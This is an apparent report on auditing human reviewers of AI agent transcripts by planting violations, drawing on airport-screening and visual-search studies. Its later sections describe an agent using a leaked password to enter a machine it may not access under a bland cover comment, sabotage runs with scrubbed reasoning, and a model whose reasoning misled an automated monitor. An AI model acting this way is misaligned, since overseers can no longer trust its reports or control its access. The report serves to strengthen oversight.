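new reliability = *k* × old reliability ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × old reliability)

Here *k* is the new number of events divided by the old number. With 40 events instead of 100, *k* is 0.4 and reliability falls from 0.7 to 0.48.

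Screeners' scores on the fictional items also predicted how well they did in covert tests, in which auditors tried to smuggle prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught the item in 79% of the 1,184 tests, and the odds of catching it were nearly 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in a screener's score. An earlier comparison had found such a link in one set of data but not in another.

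The system has known faults, and transcripts with planted violations could easily share them:

- Screeners in an earlier study thought that about a third of the images looked unrealistic, and some screeners recognise fictional items because they look artificial.
- Screeners caught a larger share of fictional items than of real ones in covert tests, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that someone finds 90% of real weapons.
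- Scores rose over the four years, perhaps partly because screeners had seen the same images before. As more people approached a perfect score, the scores became worse at telling them apart.
- The data did not include usable false-alarm rates, so a screener who pressed the button for every bag would have had a perfect score.
- When the system reports that a suspicious item is not fictional, a screener may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe.

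### Planting violations in transcripts

If the developer adds 40 transcripts with planted violations to the 2,000, the share of transcripts with violations rises from 1% to 2.9% (60 of 2,040). The higher rate may change how people search, so reviewers could catch more during the audit than they normally would.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of change in searches for letters. Planted targets, followed by feedback, helped people detect the real ones. In the first experiment, the planted targets raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%, a similar multiple to that in the transcript example. The benefit seemed to come from people expecting targets more often, and feedback alone did not explain it.

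But the benefit was narrow. When people searched for both T's and O's but only one kind was planted, they got no better at finding the other. In an eye-tracking experiment with 32 people, planted targets made people look first at shapes resembling the target planted most often, but did not make them inspect more of the display.

If the same holds for transcripts, planting 40 leaked passwords would teach reviewers to look for passwords, and they might still miss a strange command. The developer should plant many kinds of violation and keep a few kinds very rare. The catch rate for the rare kinds would probably better predict how reviewers handle violations that nobody has thought of. Planting violations continuously would also avoid judging reviewers' ordinary work by what they do during an audit.

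Making a convincing plant is difficult because a command inserted into a finished transcript should affect what happens later. If the command deletes a file on page 12 and the agent opens that file on page 30, a reviewer can tell that the command was planted. METR avoided this problem by telling a model to underperform or sabotage its task, recording the whole run, and having another model remove mentions of the instruction from the first model's reasoning. A developer could also reuse real violations from earlier tests. Specialists could check whole transcripts for realism in advance, and the developer could measure false alarms by mixing in transcripts that people have confirmed to be harmless.

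Planted violations can also help estimate how many real ones reviewers missed. Suppose reviewers catch 28 of the 40 planted violations, or 70%, and also report 14 real ones. The best estimate of the real total is 14 ÷ 0.7 = 20, so reviewers missed about six. With only 40 planted violations, the 95% margin of error on the catch rate is about 14 percentage points, so the number missed could plausibly be from 3 to 11. It could be higher if the real violations are subtler than the planted ones.

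Forty plants are too few to score individual reviewers. At 30 minutes each, 2,040 transcripts take 1,020 hours, roughly half a year of full-time work for one person. That person would see all 40 plants, while the average airport screener saw 345 fictional items in half a year. If ten people shared the work, each would see about four plants.

### Which records are worth keeping?

No study described here has tested process records on red-team transcripts, so the following ranking is an inference from research on gauges, X-rays and shorter texts.

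| Record | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Turns opened | Whether the reviewer reached the decisive step | She may open it without noticing the problem |
| Tool outputs expanded | Whether she saw what the commands actually did | Folding the outputs away changes how people work |
| Passage cited as grounds | Whether she found the decisive step | She can copy it from the grader's report |
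| Whether she saw the grader's verdict first | Whether her verdict was independent | An independent verdict can still be careless |
| Total time | Only whether a full reading was possible | Grows with length, breaks and confusion |
| Scrolling to the end | Almost nothing | Takes a few seconds |

Suppose an agent has to repair a backup system. At turn 60 it prints a file that contains an administrator's password, and at turn 145 it uses the password to log in to a machine it has no permission to enter, commenting only "checking the connection". To judge this transcript, a reviewer needs to see the output at turn 60 and the command at turn 145. If the page hides each output and command until she clicks on it, the developer can calculate a necessary-information score like the one for the gauges. A reviewer who reads all of the agent's comments but opens neither item would score zero, even if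 she spent an hour on the transcript and scrolled to the end.

Anthropic's incidents show why reviewers can't rely on the agent's comments alone. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public website while repeatedly stating that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic described the model as believing this, but in September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on the model's own statements. The model's reasoning also misled an automated monitor, which flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it was given the reasoning and about 50% when Anthropic removed it. Human reviewers might be persuaded in the same way. A developer could test this by hiding the reasoning from half of them until they have given a first verdict.

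A cited passage is the most useful record when the verdict is "violation", but most verdicts are "no violation", which leaves nothing to cite. The developer could instead ask reviewers to record the most suspicious step in every transcript and why it was acceptable. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had to pick the item that most resembled the target, whether or not a target was there, and the low-prevalence effect disappeared. But the effect returned when other researchers also asked whether the chosen item was a target.

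Reviewers might therefore cite turn 145 and still call it harmless. The record would at least show that they had found it, and a specialist could check the cited steps separately. Checking 2,000 steps at one minute each would take 33 hours, while rereading all the transcripts would take 1,000 hours.

Forcing people to be thorough looks less promising. Becker and colleagues list several measures that did not eliminate the low-prevalence effect, including a delay before people could answer. In two studies, people did not search more thoroughly when an eye tracker showed them which parts of a picture they had not yet looked at. A minimum time per transcript, or a button that unlocks only when the reviewer scrolls to the bottom of the page, could easily fail too.
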